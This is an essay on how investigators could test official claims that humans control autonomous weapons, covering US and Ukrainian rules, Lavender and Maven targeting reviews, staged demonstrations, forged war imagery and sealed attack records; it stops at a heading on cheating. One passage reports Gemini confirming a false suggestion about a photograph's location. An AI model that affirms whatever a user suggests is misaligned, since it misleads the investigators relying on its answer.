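The Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets a looser standard. It requires that the people who command and operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but not that anyone approve each strike. A commander could meet this standard by studying an area, choosing a target profile and launching a weapon that then finds its own targets.

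The rest of the directive makes sense only if such weapons are permitted. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden mass attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Breaking Defense quoted a statement that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

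The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch. That is a defensible reading of the directive, but it is not what "in the loop" usually means, and it would cover a crew firing a Harpy.

The directive's wording may also change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon's directives website has the version that took effect on 25 January 2023. Anyone testing an American assurance needs the text that applied on the day of the attack. Part of the policy may be unavailable because the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

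The memorandum itself mentions human oversight only when accusing competitors of neglecting it. For American systems, it calls for "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a human on the loop would meet that definition.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, what would limit the risks if a revision of the directive curtailed human judgment. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS published its article. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law. A Senate bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment",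 a phrase taken from the directive. According to NOTUS, the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

### Ukraine's rule and the tests in Crimea

Ukraine's public position is stricter, but accounts of what it prohibits differ. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stages. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which would not cover empty vehicles or radars. Mako writes in Small Wars Journal that Ukraine prohibits any use of AI in the final stage of interception.

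Mako's version cannot be literally right. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, has openly described software that steers drones onto their targets in the last seconds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*. The ban presumably covers choosing a target but not following it. All three articles paraphrase the rule, so an investigator would need the original text to know whether it covers an unoccupied truck.

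UNITED24 Media also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. This does not quite contradict the existence of a ministry rule, which could exist without a wider policy. But CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it difficult to prove that a ban on them has been broken.

In a submission to the UN, Ukraine listed the emergence of fully autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over critical military processes among the risks of military AI. This warning commits Ukraine's own forces to very little.

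The most detailed text is a training booklet for Ukrainian forces, *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2026), from the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call. It recommends meaningful human control over both target selection and the moment of attack, and says an autonomous drone that loses its link should return, shut down or neutralise itself. Ten drones hunting for soldiers with no connection to anyone would plainly violate this guidance. The booklet's checklist says that the operator "retains final decision on engagement", but it allows a launch with unconfirmed items if a superior commander authorises it. As written, that exception seems to cover the item on human control.

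Ukrainian officials have described the country's direction in different ways. In April 2026 Tsvok told AP that the aim was not "100% autonomy", and in July he said that Ukraine was not building fully autonomous weapons and that a human makes the final decision. Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, argued in April for drones that identify targets independently, as Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026) reports. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until July, said late that month that the next stage of military development would be systems able to attack independently.

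Fedorov then went further, saying that Ukraine's forces are testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza's summary of The New York Times. No deaths had been reported from "those attacks".

This is the best public evidence against the Ukrainian assurance. A recent defence minister would have known about such tests, and the admission is awkward for his government, although it also promotes a technology he favours. It does not disprove the assurance, because software that selects a target may still have to wait for a human to make Tsvok's "final call" before it attacks. If the drones attacked without approval, Tsvok's statement was false as a description of events, but the drones could still have complied with the narrow rule that Tom's Hardware describes, provided they attacked only equipment. Ukraine could also reply that testing a weapon is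 different from fielding it.

In the remarks Meduza relays, Fedorov doesn't say whether the drones had a working link when they dived, or whether the software needed an operator's answer before starting the dive. Those two details would mostly settle whether a human made the decision.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human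 control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to Thorbecke, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Of the three versions, only Bessent's mentions military decisions, and it is an official's oral summary of a private conversation. It is decent evidence that the subject came up but poor evidence of a commitment, since neither government has endorsed the wording. In November 2024, by contrast, the US and Chinese governments both published accounts of a summit that included a much narrower promise, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

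Even a signed version of Bessent's sentence would be difficult to break, because "involved" could describe the person who approves a strike, the person who fails to stop it, or the engineer who chose the target profile months earlier. China's earlier statements raise a similar problem. In a 2018 paper for UN talks in Geneva, China described lethal autonomous weapons as ones that nobody can stop after launch and that learn beyond human expectations. Few weapons now in use would fit that description, and the Harpy is not one of them.

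Other negotiations have not produced firmer wording. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that in September, opposition from the two countries made agreement on international rules doubtful.

### Twenty seconds per name

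A state can literally keep its promise that a human decides even if the person who approves an attack barely reviews it. The best-documented allegation of such cursory review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that listed people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people ordered and carried out the airstrikes.

For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the Lavender software rated how likely each person was to be a militant and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred names found the software right about 90 percent of the time, the army gave officers broad permission to use its lists. One officer said he spent 20 seconds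 on each name, often only to confirm that the person was a man, and called himself a "stamp of approval".

That check could catch very few of the errors. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Confirming the sex of the target would remove the women among them, but not a man who had inherited a militant's phone or shared his name.

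Officers didn't have to work so fast because of the list's length, either. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per name, the review would take about 770 shifts, which 26 officers could complete in a month. If the testimony is accurate, the army could have done a real review but decided against it.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were describing what people did in practice, so the existence of that requirement does not refute their account.

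The first part conflicts with other evidence. In April 2024 The Guardian reported on a recorded 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that starts with known members of a group and finds others. The army had used it in Gaza in 2021. *Questions and Answers: Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) also describes Lavender as a machine-learning system that scores people, and warns that such tools rely on faulty data.

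The lecture and the officers' accounts together make it very likely that such software existed and that the army used it to find people. The evidence on the 20-second reviews is weaker because it is anonymous testimony that reached the public mainly through one journalist. The officers were speaking against their own army, which makes them more credible, but six people cannot show how every unit worked.

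Andrew Hoskins, a professor at Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. In his view, operators please everyone when they correctly agree with the machine but gain nothing when they correctly overrule it.

Hoskins explains why reviewers might stop rejecting suggestions, but finding out whether they do takes evidence. Suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions and 100 are wrong. Reviewers who reject five have caught at most 5 percent of the mistakes, however long they spent. A high rejection rate would be more reassuring but not conclusive, since officers also reject targets for lack of aircraft. Comparing rejections with errors is more informative than measuring time per target, though time per target is the figure usually made public.

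### A thousand targets in 24 hours

Maven, a system Palantir supplies to the US military, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and prioritise targets. Newsweek reported that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. NOTUS gives the same number of attacks and says that Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic, reportedly helped to orchestrate them. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that such targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

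A day has 86,400 seconds. If $k$ teams work in parallel around the clock and each target needs one team, the average time available for each of 1,000 targets is

$$t = \frac{86{,}400 \times k}{1{,}000} = 86.4\,k \text{ seconds}$$

A single reviewer would have 86 seconds per target. Twenty teams would have 29 minutes, and a hundred would have almost two and a half hours. NOTUS gives no staffing figures, so readers can't tell from the headline number whether each target would get a glance, a careful study, or something in between.

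The relevant $k$ is the number of people who could give final approval. If a hundred teams of analysts sent their work to one commander who had to approve every strike, that commander would still have had only 86 seconds for each.

The calculation also assumes that all the checking took place on the day of the attacks, but armies prepare many targets before a war starts. One team working eight hours a day for 60 days before the war could have spent 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Even plenty of time would not guarantee a good check, as the outdated intelligence behind the Minab strike suggests.

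Like Lavender, Maven helps people select targets and is not an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, and says that this would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon. Maven might meet such a definition if its users approved whatever it proposed. The new definition would better match critics' concerns, but investigators would have to find out how carefully users reviewed Maven's proposals, which is harder to observe than a drone's wiring.

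### Records that could test an assurance

Budgets are among the easiest records to obtain but are also some of the least informative. NV reports that the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme has $1.1 billion to order slightly fewer than 200,000 drones by February 2027. These figures show the programme's scale, but not who or what will choose the drones' targets. A budget line for software that lets drones attack without a communications link would be better evidence of capability, but it would not show that the software had been used.

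Contracts can reveal which options a government wants to keep open. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected changes to its Pentagon contract that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use". The dispute shows that the Pentagon was unwilling to let a supplier rule out this use, though the Pentagon may have objected mainly to a company setting limits on the armed forces. It is not evidence that the Pentagon had built such a weapon with Claude. The public learned of the terms because Anthropic refused them, so contracts that companies sign quietly are harder to study.

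Training manuals come closer to practice. Instructions for crews to enter an area and a target profile, then launch without a communications link, would be strong evidence that an army permits autonomous attacks, and would refute a claim that its rules forbid them. A requirement for human approval is weaker evidence of what crews do, because they may ignore it under pressure. Investigators should read the exceptions first, such as the superior commander's authorisation in the Geneva Call booklet.

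Court filings carry extra weight because witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, and judges can order a government to hand over documents. A lawsuit can also help get footage released, as with the Kabul strike. But governments can often withhold military records on security grounds, and most drone strikes never reach a court.

Auditors with security clearances, unlike journalists, could draw a random sample of attacks and look up who approved each one. A public summary reporting no violations in 300 sampled strikes would support an assurance, within the 1 percent margin calculated above, far better than another official's statement would. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Those reports would help find counterexamples, but only among events the military itself recognised as incidents.

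Leaks can supply internal figures that governments leave out, such as how many people reviewed targets on a given night and how many suggestions they rejected. Investigators have to authenticate a leaked document and ask what the leaker held back. Even then, there may be gaps. As Mako points out, a drone that attacks without a data link may leave no operator log or video feed, so the attacks most likely to break the promise that a human decides are the least likely to have left a record to leak.

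## Staged demonstrations, decoys, forged images and withheld evidence

Evidence can be missing because a drone keeps no log, but armies and arms companies also mislead investigators on purpose. Most of the cases investigators have exposed involved aircraft, launchers and pictures rather than software.

### The Qaher-313

In February 2013 Iran unveiled the Qaher-313, a small black jet that it called a stealth fighter. Ahmad Vahidi, then defence minister, said it was nearly invisible to radar and could fly at low altitude. The aviation magazine FlightGlobal consulted American defence experts, who all thought the jet was a mock-up for a domestic audience.

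Iran's own pictures showed that its claimed stealth fighter was fake. RFE/RL's *Iran Cloaking Truth In Claims of New Stealth Fighter Jet* (2013) reported experts' doubts about its tiny size and stubby wings. The National Interest's *Yes, Iran Has a (Fake) Stealth Fighter* suggested that a working engine would have melted the airframe, and another article in the same magazine pointed out that the canopy had no latch. According to The Aviationist's *Our Stealth Fighter Jet is not a mock up* (2013), an Iranian site then published a clearly Photoshopped picture of the jet above a snowy mountain.

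Iran also released a video of a Qaher in flight. It left out the take-off and landing, which would have helped viewers judge the aircraft's size, and the jet banked and turned like a remote-controlled model. An analyst can put a number on that impression. In a level turn, the bank angle $\theta$ and the rate of turn $\omega$ determine the speed:

$$v = \frac{g \tan\theta}{\omega}$$

If an aircraft banks at 45 degrees and completes a quarter turn in four seconds, its turn rate $\omega$ is about 0.39 radians a second and its speed $v$ is about 25 metres a second, or 90 km/h. That is too slow for a jet fighter to stay in the air.

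Vahidi kept insisting that the Qaher could fly. Iranian media later said that the film showed two scaled-down test drones. Jennings reports in *Iran reveals unmanned naval versions of Qaher ‘stealth fighter’* that Iran displayed small unmanned versions on a ship in 2025, but that the piloted fighter never entered service.

Critics identified Iran's Qaher fighter and North Korea's Hwasong-17 film as deceptive because both had visible flaws. A company that wants to fake autonomy can use a real, working drone and hide only the fact that a person is flying it.

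### Rehearsed shows

A demonstration can also mislead when the machine works. On 10 June 1984, after three failed attempts, an American interceptor used a heat-seeking sensor to steer itself into a dummy warhead high above the Pacific. Ten years later the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the army had heated the dummy before launch and turned it side-on to make it easier for the sensor to detect. In the earlier tests, the Pentagon had also planned to blow up the target after a near miss so that the Soviet Union would think the interceptor had hit it. The auditors found that this plan had not affected the successful test. The interceptor did hit the target, but the test was weaker evidence that it could find a warhead that had not been made easier to detect.

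Tesla's 2016 film of a self-driving car shows how a company can prepare a route for a demonstration. A caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit that the engineers had mapped the route beforehand and that drivers had taken over during practice runs. One car had hit a fence while trying to park. An arms company could do something similar by loading a drone with pictures of one valley, parking a single truck there and filming until a run succeeded.

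### What would make a demonstration informative

Observers learn little from a demonstration unless the drone could have failed in front of them. They should therefore place the targets themselves, after the crew has loaded the drone and can no longer see the range. Suppose they use dice to put a truck in one of five places and tractors in the other four. A drone flying to a stored position would hit the truck one time in five by luck. The chance of four hits in four flights is

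$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{625}$$

That rules out a preset position, but a hidden operator could still be choosing the truck. The observers need their own receivers, covering mobile and satellite frequencies as well as the usual drone bands, and need to check for optical fibre. It would be even better to jam the links before the truck comes into view, at a moment the crew cannot predict.

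They also need to see every flight. A drone that finds the right target only 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, so a film of one successful flight can come from a very unreliable weapon. Both sides should agree on the number of flights beforehand and publish all of them, including crashes and flights the crew called off.

The test near Chasiv Yar that Kokhanovskyy described met part of one condition, since the Russian soldiers' positions were not prearranged. But no outsider monitored the radio spectrum, and Kokhanovskyy described only one flight, of ten drones.

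A good demonstration can establish that software is able to select a target, but not that it is unable to. A government that says its drone always waits for approval could show it waiting in repeated demonstrations and then change the setting.

### Decoys

By August 2022 the United States had sent Ukraine 16 HIMARS, lorry-mounted rocket launchers, and Russia's defence ministry had announced the destruction of several. The Washington Post reported that month that Ukraine had built wooden replicas. Russian reconnaissance drones spotted the replicas and passed their positions to warships, which fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. American officials said that every real launcher had survived, and one complained that Russia had claimed more than the United States had delivered. Comparing those totals was enough to cast doubt on the Russian claims. Outside analysts did not widely accept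 a HIMARS loss until March 2024, when Russia published drone footage of a burning launcher.

A strike on a dummy does not show that software chose the target, because a person can also misread a video feed, as happened in Kabul.

Decoys could still help to distinguish people from software if the two make different mistakes. Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on airfields. The paint may fool anyone looking from directly above, but a person can see from a low angle that it is flat. If one drone after another dived at the paint from a low angle, with a clear picture throughout, recognition software would be a better explanation than repeated pilot error. An investigator would need uncut video of many such attacks and would have to rule out that the drones were flying to preset coordinates.

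Russia also uses decoy drones. The Gerbera, a cheap foam aircraft shaped like a Shahed, usually flies with armed drones to make Ukraine waste ammunition. On radar, these decoys can make a group look too large for human pilots to control.

People have forged images of decoys. In 2026 an image appeared to show that the United States had bombed fighter jets painted on the ground at an Iranian base. One post of the image drew more than 224,000 reactions. Md. Touhidul Islam, of the fact-checking site Dismislab, reported that the image was AI-generated.

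### From a video game to generated footage

On 14 November 2017 Russia's defence ministry published pictures that it called irrefutable proof that American forces were protecting Islamic State fighters in Syria. Investigators at Bellingcat and the Conflict Intelligence Team matched one picture to a promotional video for a mobile game, *AC-130 Gunship Simulator*. Others came from footage that Iraq's defence ministry had released in 2016. The Russian ministry blamed a civilian employee and replaced the pictures but did not withdraw the accusation.

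Investigators could expose that forgery by finding the originals, but a picture that AI generates from scratch has none. BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* identified fake videos from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the three most viewed of which had more than 100 million views in total. Iranian state media shared an AI-generated picture of a downed F-35, an American-made fighter that Israel flies. Older methods also worked. A flight simulator clip, supposedly showing another F-35 being shot down, had 21.1 million views on TikTok.

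Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025, between 11:17 and 12:18 local time. At 12:05 an account in a coordinated network posted an AI-generated video of the attack, and several news outlets shared it as genuine, CyberScoop reports. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want A Revolution* (2026) concludes from the timing that somebody had planned the online operation beforehand. The video's timing alone does not quite prove this, because 48 minutes is long enough to generate a short clip. But accounts in the network had begun posting about the attack by 11:52, which makes improvisation less likely.

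The bombing was real, so checking whether it happened would not have exposed the video. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, by three specialists from the human rights group WITNESS, argues that investigators have to check whether footage is authentic separately from whether the event happened. It describes another video from that month, apparently security-camera footage of a strike on a street in Tehran. Fact-checkers located the street and declared the video genuine, but specialists in AI detection found odd blurring and thought that the blast affected passers-by unnaturally. The video's authenticity remains unsettled, although nobody disputes that the strike happened.

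According to the article, fully convincing fakes of a particular real place were not yet a widespread threat, but tampering with real footage was becoming much easier. Tampering is the bigger danger for claims about autonomy. Someone could take a genuine video of a drone hitting a truck and add a red square labelled "truck 92%", or erase the cursor the operator used to select the truck. Checking the road, shadows and explosion would not expose the edit, because they are real.

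An analyst might still detect an added square by checking how interference affects it. If the drone's computer drew the square before transmitting an analogue picture, interference should distort the square along with the truck. A square that stays crisp while the picture behind it breaks up was added after transmission, either at the ground station or by an editor. The test is less useful for digital video, where the ground station may normally add the graphics.

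Chatbots are a poor substitute for these checks. The WITNESS team gave ChatGPT an AI-generated video labelled as security footage from the Gaza border, and it named two real crossings as possible locations. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the team asked a neutral question, but when they suggested that the photograph showed the Los Angeles fires, it confirmed this. Newer models may do better, but an investigator who relies on one still has no chain of reasoning that others can repeat.

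### Forged satellite images

Satellite images used to be relatively safe evidence because few people had satellites, but in the 2026 war with Iran, forgers needed only a Google Earth picture and an AI image editor. The Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted a "before and after" pair that supposedly showed the destruction of an American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the "before" picture showed a US naval base in Bahrain and matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detector found SynthID, the hidden watermark Google puts in images from its AI tools.

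Iran had damaged the base in Bahrain, though not in the way the forged image showed, so exposing the forgery did not disprove the attack. The same was true at Evin.

On 30 July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that generated satellite images from typed descriptions. Open-source researcher Henk van Ess tested it with requests that included a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and the tool refused none of them. Google withdrew the feature the next day, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that governments would also become more likely to dismiss real images as fake. A government accused of using an autonomous weapon could dismiss genuine footage in the same way.

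### Detectors and proof of origin

Automatic detectors are less helpful than their percentage scores make them seem. One gave a fake image of burning Qatari oil fields a 73 percent chance of being AI-generated, and DW warned that such tools also flag genuine pictures. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test by Chandra and colleagues using fakes from social media, the best commercial video detector was right about 78 percent of the time. Generators and detectors have changed since 2024, so that figure is only a rough guide.

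Suppose an investigator runs a detector of that quality on 1,000 war videos, 50 of them fake, and that it is equally accurate on real and fake ones. It flags

$$0.78 \times 50 = 39 \text{ fakes} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.22 \times 950 = 209 \text{ genuine videos}$$

About 84 percent of the flagged videos are genuine. The detector may still be useful for deciding what to examine first.

Provenance methods are meant to prove where a file came from. Finding a SynthID watermark is strong evidence that a Google tool made or altered at least part of an image. Not finding one is little evidence that the image is genuine, because a forger can use a different company's tool. A watermark also does not show how much of the image was changed, so a genuine picture that somebody only retouched could look suspicious.

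Under C2PA, a technical standard from an alliance of technology and media companies, a camera attaches a digital signature to each picture, and editing software can add a signed record of later changes. Anyone can then check whether the file has changed since it was signed. But a screenshot loses the signature, many websites strip it out, and a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III after a user found a way to make the camera sign a picture that it had not authenticated.

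Even a perfect digital signature on a drone's video would only link the file to the drone's camera. To learn whether the operator or the software chose the target, investigators would need signed records of the operator's commands and the software's decisions.

### Withheld evidence

Withholding real footage is often easier than forging it. In the 1991 Gulf War, American briefers showed many films of guided bombs hitting the middle of a building, but fewer than one in ten coalition bombs were guided. The films were genuine, yet they misled viewers about the air campaign. A drone unit can mislead viewers in the same way by posting attacks in which its software correctly identified a tank and deleting those in which it mistook a tractor for one.

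Satellite operators have usually helped outsiders check such selections, but in March 2026 they began to limit what the public could see of the war with Iran. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) gives the sequence. On 6 March Planet Labs put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April Planet told customers it would indefinitely withhold images taken since about 9 March. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked every provider to do the same. Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted access but told CJR it had received no explicit request.

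Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied forces and civilians. That is a reasonable ground for a short delay. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, and he suspected that embarrassment explained the rest of the delay. His suspicion is plausible, since images had helped show who probably struck the Minab school, but nobody has published proof of the motive. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American commercial images. Iran had other suppliers, though it might still have wanted more images.

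Кенер (2026) reports in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* that Planet reopened access in early July to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. According to Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, the areas for which one reseller could not deliver sharp images had shrunk by October. But restrictions continued. Euronews (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*, that Planet's limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. Abdel-Ghani (2026) writes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

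The delays matter even when a company eventually releases everything. Open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks are most valuable in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. According to DW, the shortage of real pictures also left room for forged ones.

The Washington Post got around the block by comparing images that Iran had released of damaged American bases with older Planet pictures and coarser ones from a European satellite. Iran had every reason to exaggerate, so the reporters used the other satellite images to check its releases. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the United States had acknowledged.

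If the army that launched a drone withholds its flight log, an investigator cannot buy a copy from another supplier.

### Why lies about software are easier to keep up

A fake aircraft has to look right to everyone who can observe it. Satellites photograph it, engineers study its air intakes, and people near the airfield notice whether it ever takes off. If each of $n$ independent checks has a chance $d$ of exposing the lie, the chance that it survives is

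$$(1-d)^n$$

If each of five checks has a 40 percent chance of exposing the lie, it goes undetected about 8 percent of the time. A false statement about who chose a target may not contradict anything those observers can see. In that case $d$, the chance that each check exposes the lie, is close to zero, and adding satellites barely helps. The 8 percent figure is probably too low because real checks are rarely independent, but the first kind of lie is still easier to detect than the second.

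Lies about autonomy can still be exposed. A government that claims a human approves every attack may lose a drone whose wreckage and code show otherwise. Exaggerating a weapon's abilities is also risky, as the makers of the Uran-9 found when the vehicle lost contact with its operators in Syria.

Insiders may expose a state's false account. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. After Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected the following month, Iraq admitted that it had done so and handed over a large archive. The programmers, testers and crews behind an autonomous drone could also reveal the truth about it. But insiders also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion. A defector's account is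 much more useful if it comes with code or launch records.

Behaviour over many attacks is harder to fake than behaviour in one film. Suppose an army says that its drones hunt moving trucks without a pilot, but the drones hit 40 percent of their targets without jamming and only 5 percent when jamming cuts the radio link early in the flight. If weather, targets and satellite navigation do not explain the drop, the drones probably depend on a pilot. If an army denies using autonomous weapons, but jamming does not change its drones' hit rate and examiners find no hidden link to a pilot, the evidence counts against its denial.

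## What inspections and weapon records could add

An army that wants to prove a human chose its targets could release its recordings of each attack, but no treaty on autonomous weapons requires it to keep or share them. Researchers have proposed rules that would. Inspectors would then examine what happened in particular attacks instead of searching factories and stores for forbidden weapons.

### Why nuclear and chemical inspections transfer badly

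Nuclear inspectors can keep track of a material that is hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors measure the plutonium in civilian stores, seal the containers and install cameras. If someone removes 8 kilograms, the store holds less than the accounts show. Chemical weapons inspectors have likewise confirmed that states destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents.

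When someone copies targeting software, nothing goes missing from a store. Kallenborn points out that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all require special materials, equipment and skills, while a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that changing a software setting might make a weapon fully autonomous. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for a ban.

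Banning every uncrewed armed vehicle would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. But according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. Inspectors could read a drone's software instead, but armies would consider that far too intrusive and could load a different version the next day. Altmann quotes a US government commission that called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

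Inspectors might still detect a large programme during testing. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, propose routine visits to sites where armies develop, make, store and use nearly autonomous weapons. They expect national intelligence agencies to notice any violation big enough to threaten another country's security. That expectation was more convincing in 2013 than it is now. If the Ukrainian accounts are right, Russia has been testing self-targeting drones in attacks on Zaporizhzhia, using cheap aircraft and free recognition software. A secret test with ten quadcopters, like the one Kokhanovskyy described, would probably be too small to notice.

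### Checking after the attack

Kallenborn therefore proposes verification after use, judging from an attack and its traces whether a state broke the rules. Investigators would collect crashed drones, recover their flight logs and images, and combine these with sensor recordings of how the drones behaved. Other countries could then impose sanctions. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones, so there is plenty of wreckage. Kallenborn doesn't expect this to stop all use of autonomous weapons, but thinks it could deter the worst cases.

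Open-source verification does not require cooperation from the army under suspicion. Without that cooperation, investigators have to work with whatever survives the explosion, so governments would often decide on sanctions with evidence no better than the evidence from Zaporizhzhia.

Gubrud and Altmann would instead require armies to produce the evidence by recording the human decision behind every attack. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took a broader approach, defining what checks on military AI should achieve and proposing mechanisms for inspections and continuous monitoring.

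### How a sealed record would work

Suppose an operator uses a large drone to fire a missile at a truck. The control console saves a file of the video and other data on the operator's screen and the commands the console receives. A camera films the operator's hands on the controls. The file also contains identity codes for the operator and the commander responsible, perhaps from physical keys that the weapon needs to work. The drone keeps its own file, which includes the moment of launch.

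The army keeps both files. A "glass box", named for its hardware and software being open to inspection, sits beside the console. It stores a hash of the console's file and the time of the attack command. The console sends this hash and time to a second glass box on the drone. That box also stores the launch time and a hash of the drone's own data.

A command could have caused a launch only if it came first, for example if the command came at 14:03:12.0 and the launch at 14:03:12.4. Establishing the order of events this close together requires accurate clocks, because an ordinary quartz clock can drift by nearly two seconds a day. Finding the console's hash in the drone's recorder is evidence that the console and drone were in contact.

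Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically to copy the hashes and check the boxes. Altmann's later version also allows remote collection through a secure channel. The organisation could ask for the original files months after an attack, though probably not much more than a year after it. It might pick the attack at random or because of a specific suspicion. It would then recompute the hashes, and a mismatch would mean that someone had changed a file.

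The army creates the files, so it might try to prepare a true version and an innocent version with the same hash before the box seals either. With a good 256-bit hash function, finding such a pair takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. At a billion trillion attempts a second, this would take

$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{21}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{17} \text{ seconds} \approx 11 \text{ billion years}$$

The treaty would have to name the hash function, because an ordinary computer can produce two different files with the same hash under MD5, an older function still in use.

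Altmann argues that the scheme would cost little because armies already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. Storage would not be a problem. A minute of video from the screen and from the camera over the controls might take 75 megabytes. For 500,000 attacks a month, roughly the number of small attack drones Ukraine is said to make, that comes to 37.5 terabytes of video and 16 megabytes of console hashes. Equipping the pilots would be harder, because many work from cellars near the front that no inspector could safely visit to check a glass box.

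Most of these drones also destroy themselves when they hit. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station compute both hashes. The inspectors would then lose the separate record on the drone, and everything they received would have passed through the army's equipment. If jamming cut the link before the dive, the station's file could still show a person marking the truck for lock-on guidance, but not whether the drone later switched to a different truck.

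### How a state could cheat

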